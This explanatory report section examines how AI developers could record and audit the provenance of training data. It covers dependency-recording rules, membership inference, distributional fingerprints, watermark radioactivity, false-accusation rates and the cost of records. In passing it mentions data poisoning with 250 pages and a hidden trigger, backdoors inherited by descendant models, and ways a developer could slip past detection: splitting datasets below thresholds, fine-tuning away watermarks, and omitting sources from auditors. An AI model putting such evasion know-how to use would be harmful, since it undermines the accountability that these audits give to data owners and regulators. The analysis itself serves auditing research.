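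| Each supplier attests to its own inputs | Llama appears if the classifier's developers name it | Claude appears if ScholarQA's developers name it |

**One step back** is the easiest rule to follow, but even a careful developer can miss something important. Ai2 tried to keep Llama's output out of Olmo 3. It rebuilt one mathematical dataset with Qwen instead of Llama, and from another collection it kept only the reasoning examples that no Llama model had touched. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found that Olmo 3's fine-tuning data include prompts that Llama 3.1 had rewritten for a dataset called Big-Math. Another dataset, OpenThoughts3, took the prompts from Big-Math, and they reached Olmo 3 through OpenThoughts3.

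A one-step record misses more in some subjects than in others. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 popular fine-tuning datasets back to a total of 430. General-purpose datasets had an average depth of 1.05 steps, compared with 2.92 for mathematics, where developers repeatedly rework the same problems. One mathematical dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark without listing Omni-Math as a source. A model trained on it could do well on Omni-Math partly because those questions were in its training data.

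**Recording all direct dependencies** would catch both chains, but the work grows quickly. ModSleuth found 409 models and datasets, including indirect dependencies, behind the instruction-following version of Olmo 3. In practice the record still stops somewhere, usually at a model whose developer doesn't publish its training data. Li and colleagues also stop at anything released before 2020, because they are interested in the period since GPT-3. That limit is sensible for finding text written by modern language models, but it would be a poor one for copyright, because pirated books in older datasets are still illegal copies.

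This rule also leaves out indirect dependencies, which can matter when judging a model's test scores. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and then reported the model's score on the same set. For a related model, NVIDIA removed training examples that came from the same software projects as the test. A record would have to include the tests as well as the training data to show this difference.

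**A minimum share** would keep the record short by leaving out small sources. The EU already uses a 3% threshold to decide which public datasets a provider must name. In one of NVIDIA's reinforcement learning mixtures, a 3% rule would keep the dataset Skywork-OR1, which supplied 5.44% of the data, and drop DAPO-Math, which supplied 1.36%.

But a small share can have a large effect, as the experiments with 250 poisoned documents showed. In the invented run R1, D3 supplied 5% of the examples, but the rows descending from Orrin-4 made up only 1.2% of them. The lab would have to record the purchase but not the company whose terms it may have broken. A developer could also split a dataset into smaller parts to stay below the limit.

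A better version of the rule would measure a filter's share by the amount of data it selected. The FineMath classifier would then count for all of FineMath, and Llama would count through the classifier. This version would work for Llama but not for poisoned pages.

**Attestation by suppliers** divides the work of tracing among developers. The classifier's developers would state that they used Llama's grades, FineMath's developers would state that they used the classifier, and SmolLM3's developers would link to FineMath's statement. Each team would have to investigate only its own inputs, but a reader could follow the links all the way back. Hong and colleagues designed their maps to fit together this way, so each map stops when it reaches another large model, which they assume can have its own map.

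This looks like the most practical of the four rules, provided each supplier gives exact versions and includes filters and judges. But it relies on every supplier being honest, well informed and still around. The vendor in the example gave a false statement. Hong and colleagues also identified six sources in Olmo 3's history that no longer existed or whose documentation they could not find. A developer should enter "unknown" where the trail ends, so that readers don't mistake a missing statement for a clean history.

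### Models of mixed origin

*Models don't have passports*, a 2026 paper by Chang, Shah and colleagues from Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, argues that sorting models by the country of the company that released them, as governments often do, can mislead. NVIDIA, an American company, built some of its Nemotron models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama. A buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could therefore choose an American model built from a Chinese one.

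The paper tested whether this ancestry remains visible in the finished models. For each Nemotron model, VAIL found the 100 models in its catalogue that behaved most like it. Qwen models made up 28.1% of these neighbours for Nemotron models built on Qwen, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, and 3.9% for those built on Llama. Cisco's tool, which compares weights, put the three groups in the same order using 15 neighbours per model, with Qwen shares of 20.9%, 11.9% and 0%.

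NVIDIA's own models behaved more like Qwen models than expected given Qwen's 14.9% share of VAIL's catalogue, but their weights showed no such resemblance. NVIDIA has used Qwen to write synthetic data, which might explain the mismatch, but Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as differences between the two catalogues. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate rather than as proof that one model was derived from another.

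Chang and colleagues argue that how far back a record should go depends on the risk. A buyer worried about a foreign company reading its data needs to know who runs the servers and who can update the model. An open Qwen model on the buyer's own machines, for example, may give Alibaba no access. A buyer worried about inherited flaws needs the history of the weights and training data. Chang and colleagues suggest a model bill of materials that covers both, including the models that generated synthetic data or scored answers.

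Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument, because customers who worry about a model's ancestry are likely to buy more security products. It has released its comparison tool as open source and promotes it by warning that documentation on public sites "can be faked". The warning is fair, but the paper's test relied on NVIDIA's documentation to decide which models descended from Qwen.

Cisco's Constitution is also much narrower than the bill of materials. It treats two models as unrelated when the link between them is in doubt, because a false accusation can do immediate damage, and it doesn't count training on synthetic data as a link. The Llama grades used in making SmolLM3 would not qualify, and the Claude examples used for DR Tulu probably wouldn't either. These rules suit a security team that has found a backdoor in a base model and wants to know which other models inherited its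 weights, but they would not help a provider trace its outputs.

### Closed labs

Outsiders could trace SmolLM3, DR Tulu and Olmo 3 because their developers published so much, but they can't do the same for the leading closed models. Hong and colleagues found only 74 links for Claude 4, about a twentieth of the number for Olmo 3, and 23 of the 56 items on Claude 4's map were benchmarks. The map is small because Anthropic disclosed so little, and Claude 4's real history may well be more complicated than Olmo 3's. A regulator who favored models with fewer known dependencies would therefore reward developers for disclosing less.

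The gap affects open models too. Of the 15 families that Hong and colleagues mapped, all but Mistral 7B had links to closed models. Even Ai2's record of Olmo 3 can't go back further than GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data in any detail.

A closed lab could run a system like ModSleuth on its own code and internal documents, then show the result to an auditor. The lab would know far more than an outsider, but it might still miss something. According to Hong and colleagues, an early version of Claude 4 repeated false information that Claude 3 had made up. Those outputs led Anthropic to trace the problem to text by Claude 3 that it had accidentally scraped from the web. Its engineers hadn't chosen Claude 3 as a source, so a record of their decisions would not have included it.

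## Whether omissions can be detected in the finished model

Claude 4's outputs led Anthropic to the Claude 3 text in the model's training data. An outsider could try this deliberately, by testing a finished model for traces of a source that its developer left out of the record. If such tests worked well, a lab that hid D3 from its auditor would still risk discovery. The tests would also work on existing models, whereas proofs made during training require the lab to prepare in advance.

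### Membership inference

A membership inference test is meant to determine whether a model trained on a particular text. Models usually predict a text better after training on it, so in the simplest version, the model's loss on the text is measured and a low loss is treated as a sign of training. But some texts are easy to predict anyway. A model will predict a standard software licence well even if it did not train on that copy, because so many licences have similar wording.

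The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests, corrects for this with reference models:

1. The tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so about half of them have seen any given text.
2. She measures every reference model's loss on the text in question. This gives one range of losses for the models that saw it and another for those that didn't.
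3. She measures the suspect model's loss, $\ell$.
4. She computes $\Lambda = p(\ell \mid \text{seen}) / p(\ell \mid \text{not seen})$. A value well above 1 suggests that the suspect trained on the text, and a value of 1 tells her nothing.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to see how well membership inference works on language models. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained once over the amount of data recommended for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, at 85 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, the AUC was 0.553. A model with 140 million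 parameters reached 0.753 when trained once on only about a seventh of the recommended data.

Repetition made training texts easier to detect. When a model with 140 million parameters was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Longer texts and texts used late in training also tended to be easier to detect. A small fine-tuning set that a lab repeats at the end of training is therefore a better target for detection than a web page in the pretraining data.

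LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 287 were not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues also tried to get the model to reproduce the texts, which would be much stronger evidence. They estimated that even the easiest text would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

LiRA is also impractical for an outsider. It requires the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each token, which commercial providers often hide, and rough knowledge of how the developer built and trained the model. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for most of their tests, and nobody will train that many frontier models to check whether a book was in the training data.

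Tests that don't use reference models need less compute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, ran six of them on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513.

Earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because of a flaw in how they chose their texts. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 as unseen ones. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that a simple program could tell the two groups apart by counting words, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles with a false alarm rate of 5%, which beat every published test on that benchmark. Those tests may therefore have been detecting the age of the articles rather than whether a model had trained on them.

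Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a checkpoint from the middle of Pythia's training. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data and published the order, so the texts just before and just after the checkpoint differed only in whether the model had seen them. Word-counting programs scored about 0.5 on these texts. The result doesn't rule out better tests for particular kinds of data, because the experiments covered mostly English web text and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and earlier work had some success with computer code.

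Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that membership inference cannot prove a model trained on someone's data, because nobody can measure the false alarm rate without a copy of the model trained without that data. An author in a real dispute has no such copy. To get around this, she could generate 1,000 random strings before publishing her web page, put one on the page and keep the other 999 private. If the model predicts the published string better than all the others, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. But a developer's filters might remove a random string as junk, and a large model trained on it only once may not memorize it.

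### Pooling many texts

A publisher with a large archive can combine weak evidence from thousands of texts. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed this approach, called dataset inference, in 2024. The tester compares the model's scores on the disputed texts with its scores on similar texts that can't have been in its training data.

Suppose the scores for seen and unseen texts follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.553, the figure for Hayes and colleagues' largest model, means that the centres of the curves are about $d = 0.19$ standard deviations apart. With $n$ texts in each group, the gap between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is

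$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is about 1.3, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 texts in each group, it is about 4.2, and chance would produce a value that high less than once in 50,000 tests. The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, although articles from one newspaper often repeat each other. It also uses LiRA's AUC, whereas the simple loss test had an AUC of only 0.513 on the billion-parameter Pythia model. If that tiny advantage over guessing is real, the publisher would need about 8,500 texts in each group to reach a $z$ of 3.

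Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. Suppose a newspaper compares 1,000 published articles with 1,000 unpublished drafts. If the drafts are slightly rougher, and this makes them 0.19 standard deviations harder to predict, the test will give the same $z$ of 4.2 even if the model was trained on neither group. The newspaper needs unseen texts that match the published ones in every other way, and most publishers have no reason to keep such texts.

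### Distributional fingerprints

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, test a model's outputs for the general character of a dataset. They designed the test for a dispute in which an online clinic suspects someone of fine-tuning a model on its patients' conversations with doctors. The trainer claims to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. The clinic can question the model but can't see its weights or probabilities.

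1. The clinic sends blank or neutral prompts, so that its own questions don't push the model towards medical answers that resemble its data.
2. It varies the answers slightly, turns them into new prompts, and repeats this until it has about 2,000 outputs.
3. It gives each word $w$ a relevance score, $r(w) = \sqrt{f_D(w)}\,\log\frac{f_D(w)}{f_L(w)}$, where $f_D$ is the word's frequency in the dataset and $f_L$ its frequency in ordinary language. Words that are unusually common in the dataset score highest.
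4. It compares the outputs with about 2,000 of its own conversations. The final score is $m / e^{k\gamma}$, where $m$ measures similarity of meaning, $\gamma$ measures the difference in word use and $k$ is a constant. A high score requires both to match.
5. It concludes that the trainer used the data if the score is reliably above 0.5.

The table gives the scores when Huang and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models with the clinic's original conversations.

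| What the trainer did with 7,000 conversations | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on them directly | 0.617 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrased them first | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.562 |
| Trained a teacher on them, then distilled it into a student using ChatGPT's conversations | 0.634 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

The models scored about 0.46 or less when compared with the ChatGPT conversations instead. Paraphrasing lowered the scores, but none fell below 0.5 as a result. The clinic doesn't need to know which conversations the trainer took, since models trained directly on one part of the collection also scored above 0.5 against a different part. The test also worked on a commercial model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 3,000 medical texts.

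On average, over a range of thresholds that worked well, the test detected 95.62% of the models that had used the data and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the comparisons with unrelated data. These figures are probably optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at scores from the same few datasets.

The paraphrasing was also fairly light. "ChatDoctor" was among the most distinctive words in the clinic's data, and it remained so in the output of a model trained on the paraphrased version. A trainer who wanted to hide the source would presumably delete such words first. In the legal experiments, the test had to tell Delaware court judgments from Arizona ones, and the state names were among the words that distinguished them.

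Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence weakens or disappears when a small amount of the owner's data is mixed into a lot of other text. The smallest share in their reported mixtures was 25%. In the invented run R1, D3 was 5% of the examples, and the lab's model had already rewritten every conversation. The contractors who wrote most of the original answers also probably wrote less distinctively than a clinic's doctors.

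### Watermarks in a student model

A provider can make its outputs easier to recognise by marking them before anyone collects them. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) explains a common method, which is the basis of Meta's TextSeal watermark. At each step, the model gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p_v$. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, gives each candidate a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$.

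Suppose "quick" has probability 0.6 and "fast" has 0.4, and the key gives them $R_v$ values of 0.5 and 0.7. Then "quick" scores $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.32$ and "fast" scores $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the model writes "fast". Over many different keys it would still choose "quick" 60% of the time, so readers don't notice the mark. Someone with the key can recompute the $R_v$ values and check whether the text contains more tokens with high values than chance would produce. The mark is weak where the model has little choice, as in a standard formula or a line of code.

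In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's bias toward certain tokens, an effect they called radioactivity. In favourable conditions, they could detect it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But their test for outsiders, who see only the student's answers, depends on those answers repeating short sequences of tokens from the watermarked text.

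*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, describes a more sensitive test for outsiders. The provider has its own model answer 512 prompts under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys it had never used before. For each set of answers, it calculates how a small model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. It makes the same calculation for the suspect model's answers to 1,900 other questions. After removing the changes that unmarked models also produce, it ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect model's. If the suspect model has no connection with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

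The experiment used 1,200 student models, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters, trained on a teacher model's solutions to maths problems. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark used the shortest sequence of earlier tokens, compared with 29% for the 2024 test. When the watermark used three earlier tokens, the new test detected 45% and the 2024 test detected 1.3%.

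Chang and colleagues then tried to remove the mark. Light compression of the students' weights made almost no difference to detection, and the test still worked after further reinforcement learning. But when they continued fine-tuning the students on unmarked reasoning examples, detection fell to 3% at a false alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. The students' maths scores also rose by 4.8 points, so a developer could remove the evidence by accident while improving the model.

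Detection was also at chance level when 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, and it exceeded 90% only when at least three quarters did. The subject of the provider's questions mattered too. With the three-token watermark and a 1% false alarm rate, the test detected 83% of student models when it used problems from the same maths collection, 10% with simpler school problems and 1% with general chat.

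*WoE Wrote It? (2026)* found that another watermark also passed to a student model. However, the test's false alarm rate for students trained on unmarked text was slightly above the intended 1%. The paper recommends that testers train such students themselves and include them when setting the threshold.

Commercial providers have started watermarking text. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark doesn't affect quality and that other major developers will add their own to comply with EU rules. For several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Many customers who collect training data change these settings to get more varied answers.

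Claude's watermark also can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. If Anthropic found the watermark in a rival's model, it would need account records to work out who had collected the text. The rival might not have collected any text directly from Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to tidy up or translate their own drafts could leave a watermark in them. As more of this text appears online, any developer that crawls the web will train on some of it.

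### Testing whether one model descends from another

Some tests look for a relationship between two models without relying on a watermark. In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained two comparison groups of small models, one on a teacher model's reasoning and the other only on correct answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the base for the suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a false alarm rate of 2%.

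The result is impressive for one teacher and one type of student, but the models that hadn't been distilled from the teacher were unusually easy to recognise because they had never trained on any reasoning. A real lab that hadn't distilled the teacher would probably train on reasoning from its own model or someone else's, and its model might then predict the teacher's reasoning quite well. The tester also needs the suspected model's token probabilities and a reasonable guess at its base model.

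*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models (2026)* describes a method that starts with a list of possible ancestors and removes those that don't resemble the model being tested. The method limits the probability of removing a true ancestor, but not the probability of keeping an unrelated model. It also can't find an ancestor missing from the original list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models (2025)* describes a method that doesn't require the teacher model's weights, but its experiments were on models that classify or generate images.

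### How many accusations would be false

A test with a low false alarm rate can still lead to many false accusations against developers if few models used the data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 models, of which 20 trained on its archive. The test detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980. It flags 18 models correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than a third of the resulting accusations would be false.

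In general, if a share $\pi$ of the models used the data, the test detects a share $t$ of them, and the false alarm rate is $f$, the probability that a flagged model is guilty is

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to the same 1,000 models, using the error rates from the experiments. Those rates might well be higher for real commercial models.

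| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's test | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Fingerprints (Huang and colleagues) | 95.62% | 4.38% | 19 | 43 | 31% |
| Watermark, one token (Chang and colleagues) | 79% | 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Watermark, three tokens (Chang and colleagues) | 45% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

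The fingerprint test detects the most models but also has the highest false alarm rate. In a search across many models, a low false alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate.

The results improve if other evidence has narrowed the search. If the publisher used account activity to reduce its list to 40 models, and 20 of them had used the data, its test would still find 18 and would probably produce no false positives. These tests are therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for scanning every model on the market.

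### Models that claim to be another company's assistant

A model can introduce itself as a rival's product without having been distilled from it, though people often treat this as proof of distillation. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often said it was ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers could easily do this, but so could one trained only on the web, where people have posted huge numbers of conversations with ChatGPT. Public fine-tuning sets such as WildChat also contain such conversations. Hohensinner and colleagues note that more and more models train on text that other models wrote.

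If a model calls itself ChatGPT, the strength of this evidence for distillation depends on how much more often distilled models do so than other models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so would 40% of models trained on ordinary web text. If 2% of all models were distilled from ChatGPT, the claim would raise the probability that a particular model was distilled from 2% to only about 3%. A model that gives its own name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a distiller can search the collected answers for "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" and delete or replace them.

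### Which omissions a test could reveal

A lab that left a source out of its record would have more to fear from these tests in some cases than in others.

| Omitted source | Could a test on the model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A distinctive dataset that supplied most of the fine-tuning | Probably, if the owner suspects the model and has similar texts to compare |
| Watermarked answers that supplied most of the training in one subject | Often, unless the lab rewrote them or trained further on other text |
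| A large collection of books that the model read several times | Possibly, if the owner has matching texts that the model can't have seen |
| D3, which was 5% of run R1 and had been rewritten | Unlikely |
| A single web page that the model read once | Almost certainly not |
| 250 poisoned pages | Only if the tester already knows or finds the trigger |
| Data used only to train a filter or a judge | Almost certainly not |

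Orrin-4's answers would be hard to detect even if its provider had watermarked them. Rows derived from them made up about 1.2% of the examples in R1, far below the share that Chang and colleagues needed for detection. The lab's model had also rewritten the answers in its own words, which would have replaced most of the watermarked word choices. If the provider tested the lab's model and found no watermark, it therefore couldn't conclude that the lab hadn't used Orrin-4's outputs.

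Filters leave even less evidence in the finished model. A model trained on D9, the web pages that the classifier K selected, is exposed to none of the vendor's conversations, and another filter might have kept many of the same pages.

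## What records cost at frontier scale

A lab can't tell from the finished model which pages the classifier K selected, so it has to record them when K runs. Frontier labs could object that they can't do this for trillions of tokens. Whether they are right depends on how much disk space and computing time the records require, how much work engineers must do on the record-keeping software, and how many hours people must spend checking sources and contracts.

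### Disk space for training data

The calculations below use round numbers for illustration. If a lab trains on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, and the average document has 1,000 tokens, the training data contains 15 billion documents.

| Item | Sum | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata for every document | 15 billion × 200 bytes | 3 TB |
| A hash of every document | 15 billion × 32 bytes | 480 GB |
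| Merkle proof for one document | 34 hashes × 32 bytes | 1.1 kB |

The leading labs don't publish the number of documents they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.16 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Metadata and hashes for all the documents would take up about 730 GB, which fits on a laptop.

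The allowance of 200 bytes may be too small. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) tested a tool that records who contributed to each page of Chinese Wikipedia. Because a page can have many authors, the records for the whole collection added 23% to the size of the tokenised text, or about 1.5 kB a page. At that rate, records for 15 billion documents would need about 22 TB.

A full record would also cover the pages that the lab's filters rejected. Graf and colleagues measured a pass rate of 5.5%. At that rate, the lab would have about 18 times as many documents to record, and the 3.5 TB of metadata and hashes would grow to about 63 TB.

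Cloud companies charge very roughly $20 a month to store a terabyte, so 63 TB would cost about $15,000 a year. Labs rarely disclose what their largest training runs cost, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A year of storage would add less than 0.02% to that.

### Disk space for serving logs

A serving log is much bigger because it grows every day. Suppose a provider processes 10 trillion tokens a day across 5 billion requests. Storing each token as a 4-byte number adds 40 TB a day to the log, or 14.6 petabytes (PB, 1,000 TB each) a year. Keeping only 200 bytes of metadata and a 32-byte hash for each request adds about 1.2 TB a day.

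The largest providers have already passed the assumed volume. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across Google's products, or about 107 trillion a day. The programming interfaces, which matter most for output collection, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion for July, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives nearly 32 billion for October.

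| Volume | Tokens a day | Full text a day | Full text a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed provider | 10 trillion | 40 TB | 14.6 PB |
| Google's programming interfaces, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 184 TB | 67 PB |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 107 trillion | 427 TB | 156 PB |

Request counts are harder to find. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini API requests more than double in five months*, citing The Information, gives roughly 85 billion requests for August 2025, or about 2.7 billion a day. Metadata and hashes for those would take up 640 GB a day, and only 6.4 TB even if the number of requests has since grown tenfold.

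At $20 a terabyte per month, storing a year of full text from Google's APIs would cost about $16 million a year. That is a noticeable sum, but storing a million tokens (4 MB) for a year costs only a tenth of a cent, while providers typically charge between a few cents and tens of dollars to process them. A provider could make the log considerably smaller by storing only the new text in each request, because chat apps usually resend the whole conversation with each message. In a conversation of 20 turns with 500 new tokens each, the model processes 105,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new.

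Storage is even less of a burden for customers. According to Google, more than 375 of its cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months. Storing a trillion tokens would take 4 TB, which fits on a single hard drive. The vendor that collected 12,000 answers from Orrin-4 could have kept every prompt, setting and date in a file small enough to email. For providers, promises about users' privacy limit logging more than the price of disks does.

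### Computing time

Hashing the training data is quick. A modern processor core can compute SHA-256 hashes at around 1 GB a second, so it could hash FineWeb's 44 TB in about 12 hours. Cryptographic proofs of training are far slower, but a lab can keep ordinary records without them.

Following each document through a data pipeline takes more work. Xue's tool adds one call where the program writes a record to disk. The call hashes the record and stores the hash with a list of the record's sources, which point to authors and licences. When the program packs the documents into one long file of tokens, the tool stores each document's token count. Adding up these counts gives each document's position in the file, so the tool doesn't need an entry for every token.

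Xue added the tool to two widely used data-processing programs and measured the drop in throughput (data processed per unit of time). On up to 219,555 Wikipedia pages, throughput fell by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's Datasets library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with Datatrove. On source code from the Linux kernel, it fell by at most about 1% with Datasets but by up to 41.2% with Datatrove. The code files were small and quick to process, so the fixed work of recording each one took up a larger share of the time.

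These percentages apply to data preparation, which runs mostly on CPUs, not to training on GPUs. With a 41.2% drop in throughput, the same work takes about 1.7 times as long, so a lab that spent $1 million on processing its data would pay about $700,000 more. Xue's figures are hard to extrapolate, though, because the largest test had 712 million tokens, about 1/21,000 of the assumed corpus, and the slowdown with Datatrove varied erratically from one size to the next.

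Two other measurements suggest that overhead depends heavily on what the lab tracks. *Traceprop* (2026) reports about 1% overhead for recording which rows of a source file produced an array of a million numbers. *ProvQML* (2026) traces each weight at every training step back to the training values behind it, and its overhead was much larger. Training a simple spam classifier with 57 input features took 273 seconds with tracking and 54 without.

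Nobody could record which documents changed which weights in a large language model. A trillion weights and 15 billion documents make $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ pairs, and at one bit per pair the record would take up almost two billion terabytes. It would also be nearly useless, because most documents change most of the weights at least slightly.

A training run itself produces a much smaller record. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes the use of yProv4ML, a library that writes records in W3C's PROV format, on models trained on satellite images. The models had 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters and ran on 8 to 128 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer. The library records settings, input and output files, and measurements such as loss and energy use. A sample record shrank from 39.8 MB to about 2.4 MB when the library moved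 the measurements into a more compact format. If each of 100,000 GPUs wrote a file of that size, the total would be about 235 GB.

That paper claims "minimal overhead" but measures only file size, not the effect on training speed. A companion paper, *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025), mentions a test on more than 500 GPUs but also gives no figure for the slowdown. The two papers are fair evidence that a closed lab could log its runs automatically, but not that it could trace individual documents, because the library logs a dataset as a whole.

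In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose a stricter system in which every step of a pipeline produces a signed record and secure hardware protects the process. They tried it on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the trials provide little evidence about a run on thousands of machines.

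### Searching trillions of tokens

Records are useful only if somebody can search them. Ai2's public tool OLMoTrace searches all of an OLMo model's training text for phrases from the model's answers. For each match, the user can open the training document and often see the URL of the original web page.

The system relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This sorting puts positions where the same phrase begins next to each other. To look up a phrase, the system checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats this about 40 times. If the exact phrase isn't in the corpus, the search ends between its two nearest neighbours, one of which shares the longest opening with it. One search from each position in the answer therefore finds the longest matching passage.

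The system then keeps the passages whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, and displays up to ten documents for each. Liu and colleagues ran the search on one machine with 40 TB of fast disks and no GPUs. On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, and Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer. Small edits can also hide a text's source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. It scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near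 the top.

A closed lab could run such a search on its own data and let an auditor enter phrases without giving the auditor the files. At the same ratio of disk to text, 15 trillion tokens would need about 130 TB of fast disks, which would cost about $156,000 a year at an assumed $100 per terabyte per month. So a frontier lab can't plausibly claim that its training data are too large to search. But the search covers only the text the lab chose to index, and it can't distinguish a licensed copy of an article from a pirated one unless the lab recorded where each came from.

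### Engineers and reviewers

The software for keeping records can be short. Xue connected the tool to each data-processing program with about five lines of code. But Datatrove's standard tokeniser and the one in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, discard information about authors when they turn text into tokens. A lab would have to find every program that does this, agree on common field names, and keep the connections working as its engineers change the code.

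No lab has published what this would cost. A guess of 20 engineers at $500,000 each gives $10 million a year, more than 600 times the $15,000 for storing the document records. The same engineers could serve many models, which would lower the cost per model. Padovani and colleagues observe that developers often notice the extra work of provenance before its benefits. This may explain better than any technical obstacle why detailed records are rare.

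People also have to judge whether the lab may use each source. If the lab has 2,000 purchased or licensed sources and a reviewer spends four hours on each, the work takes 8,000 hours, or about four people for a year. Reviewing 15 billion documents at one second each would take more than 2,000 working years, so people should review the sources and contracts and software has to apply their decisions to individual documents.

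IBM's trial of the Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards is the best available evidence on reviewers' time. Montgomery reports that over eight months the average processing time for a data clearance request fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. With the same staff, IBM could then clear about two and a half times as many requests. This helped because by August 2024 the company had already received more requests than in all of 2023.

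However, IBM introduced other technology and process changes during the same months, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the standards. Montgomery, who was IBM's chief privacy officer, gives percentages but no hours or staff numbers. IBM also helped test the standards and sells AI governance services. The trial makes it plausible that a standard form saves a closed lab time when it buys data. It provides no evidence about web pages or the answers a model writes during training, because nobody files clearance requests for those.

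Engineering and staff time, rather than storage, limit the records a lab can keep of its training data, because the lab can buy disks in an afternoon but can't quickly find out who owns 50,000 conversations.

### Data that merge, change or disappear

The calculations so far assume that each document has one source and stays the same. But a deduplicated document can have several sources, so the lab has to store a link from each dropped copy to the one it kept. With five dropped copies per kept document and 64 bytes per link, the links add about 4.8 TB.

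Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. Deduplication programs often group pages in chains, so if page A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even when A and C have little in common. If the lab keeps A, a record that lists C as another source of the same text would be wrong. The lab should record which pairs matched and how closely.

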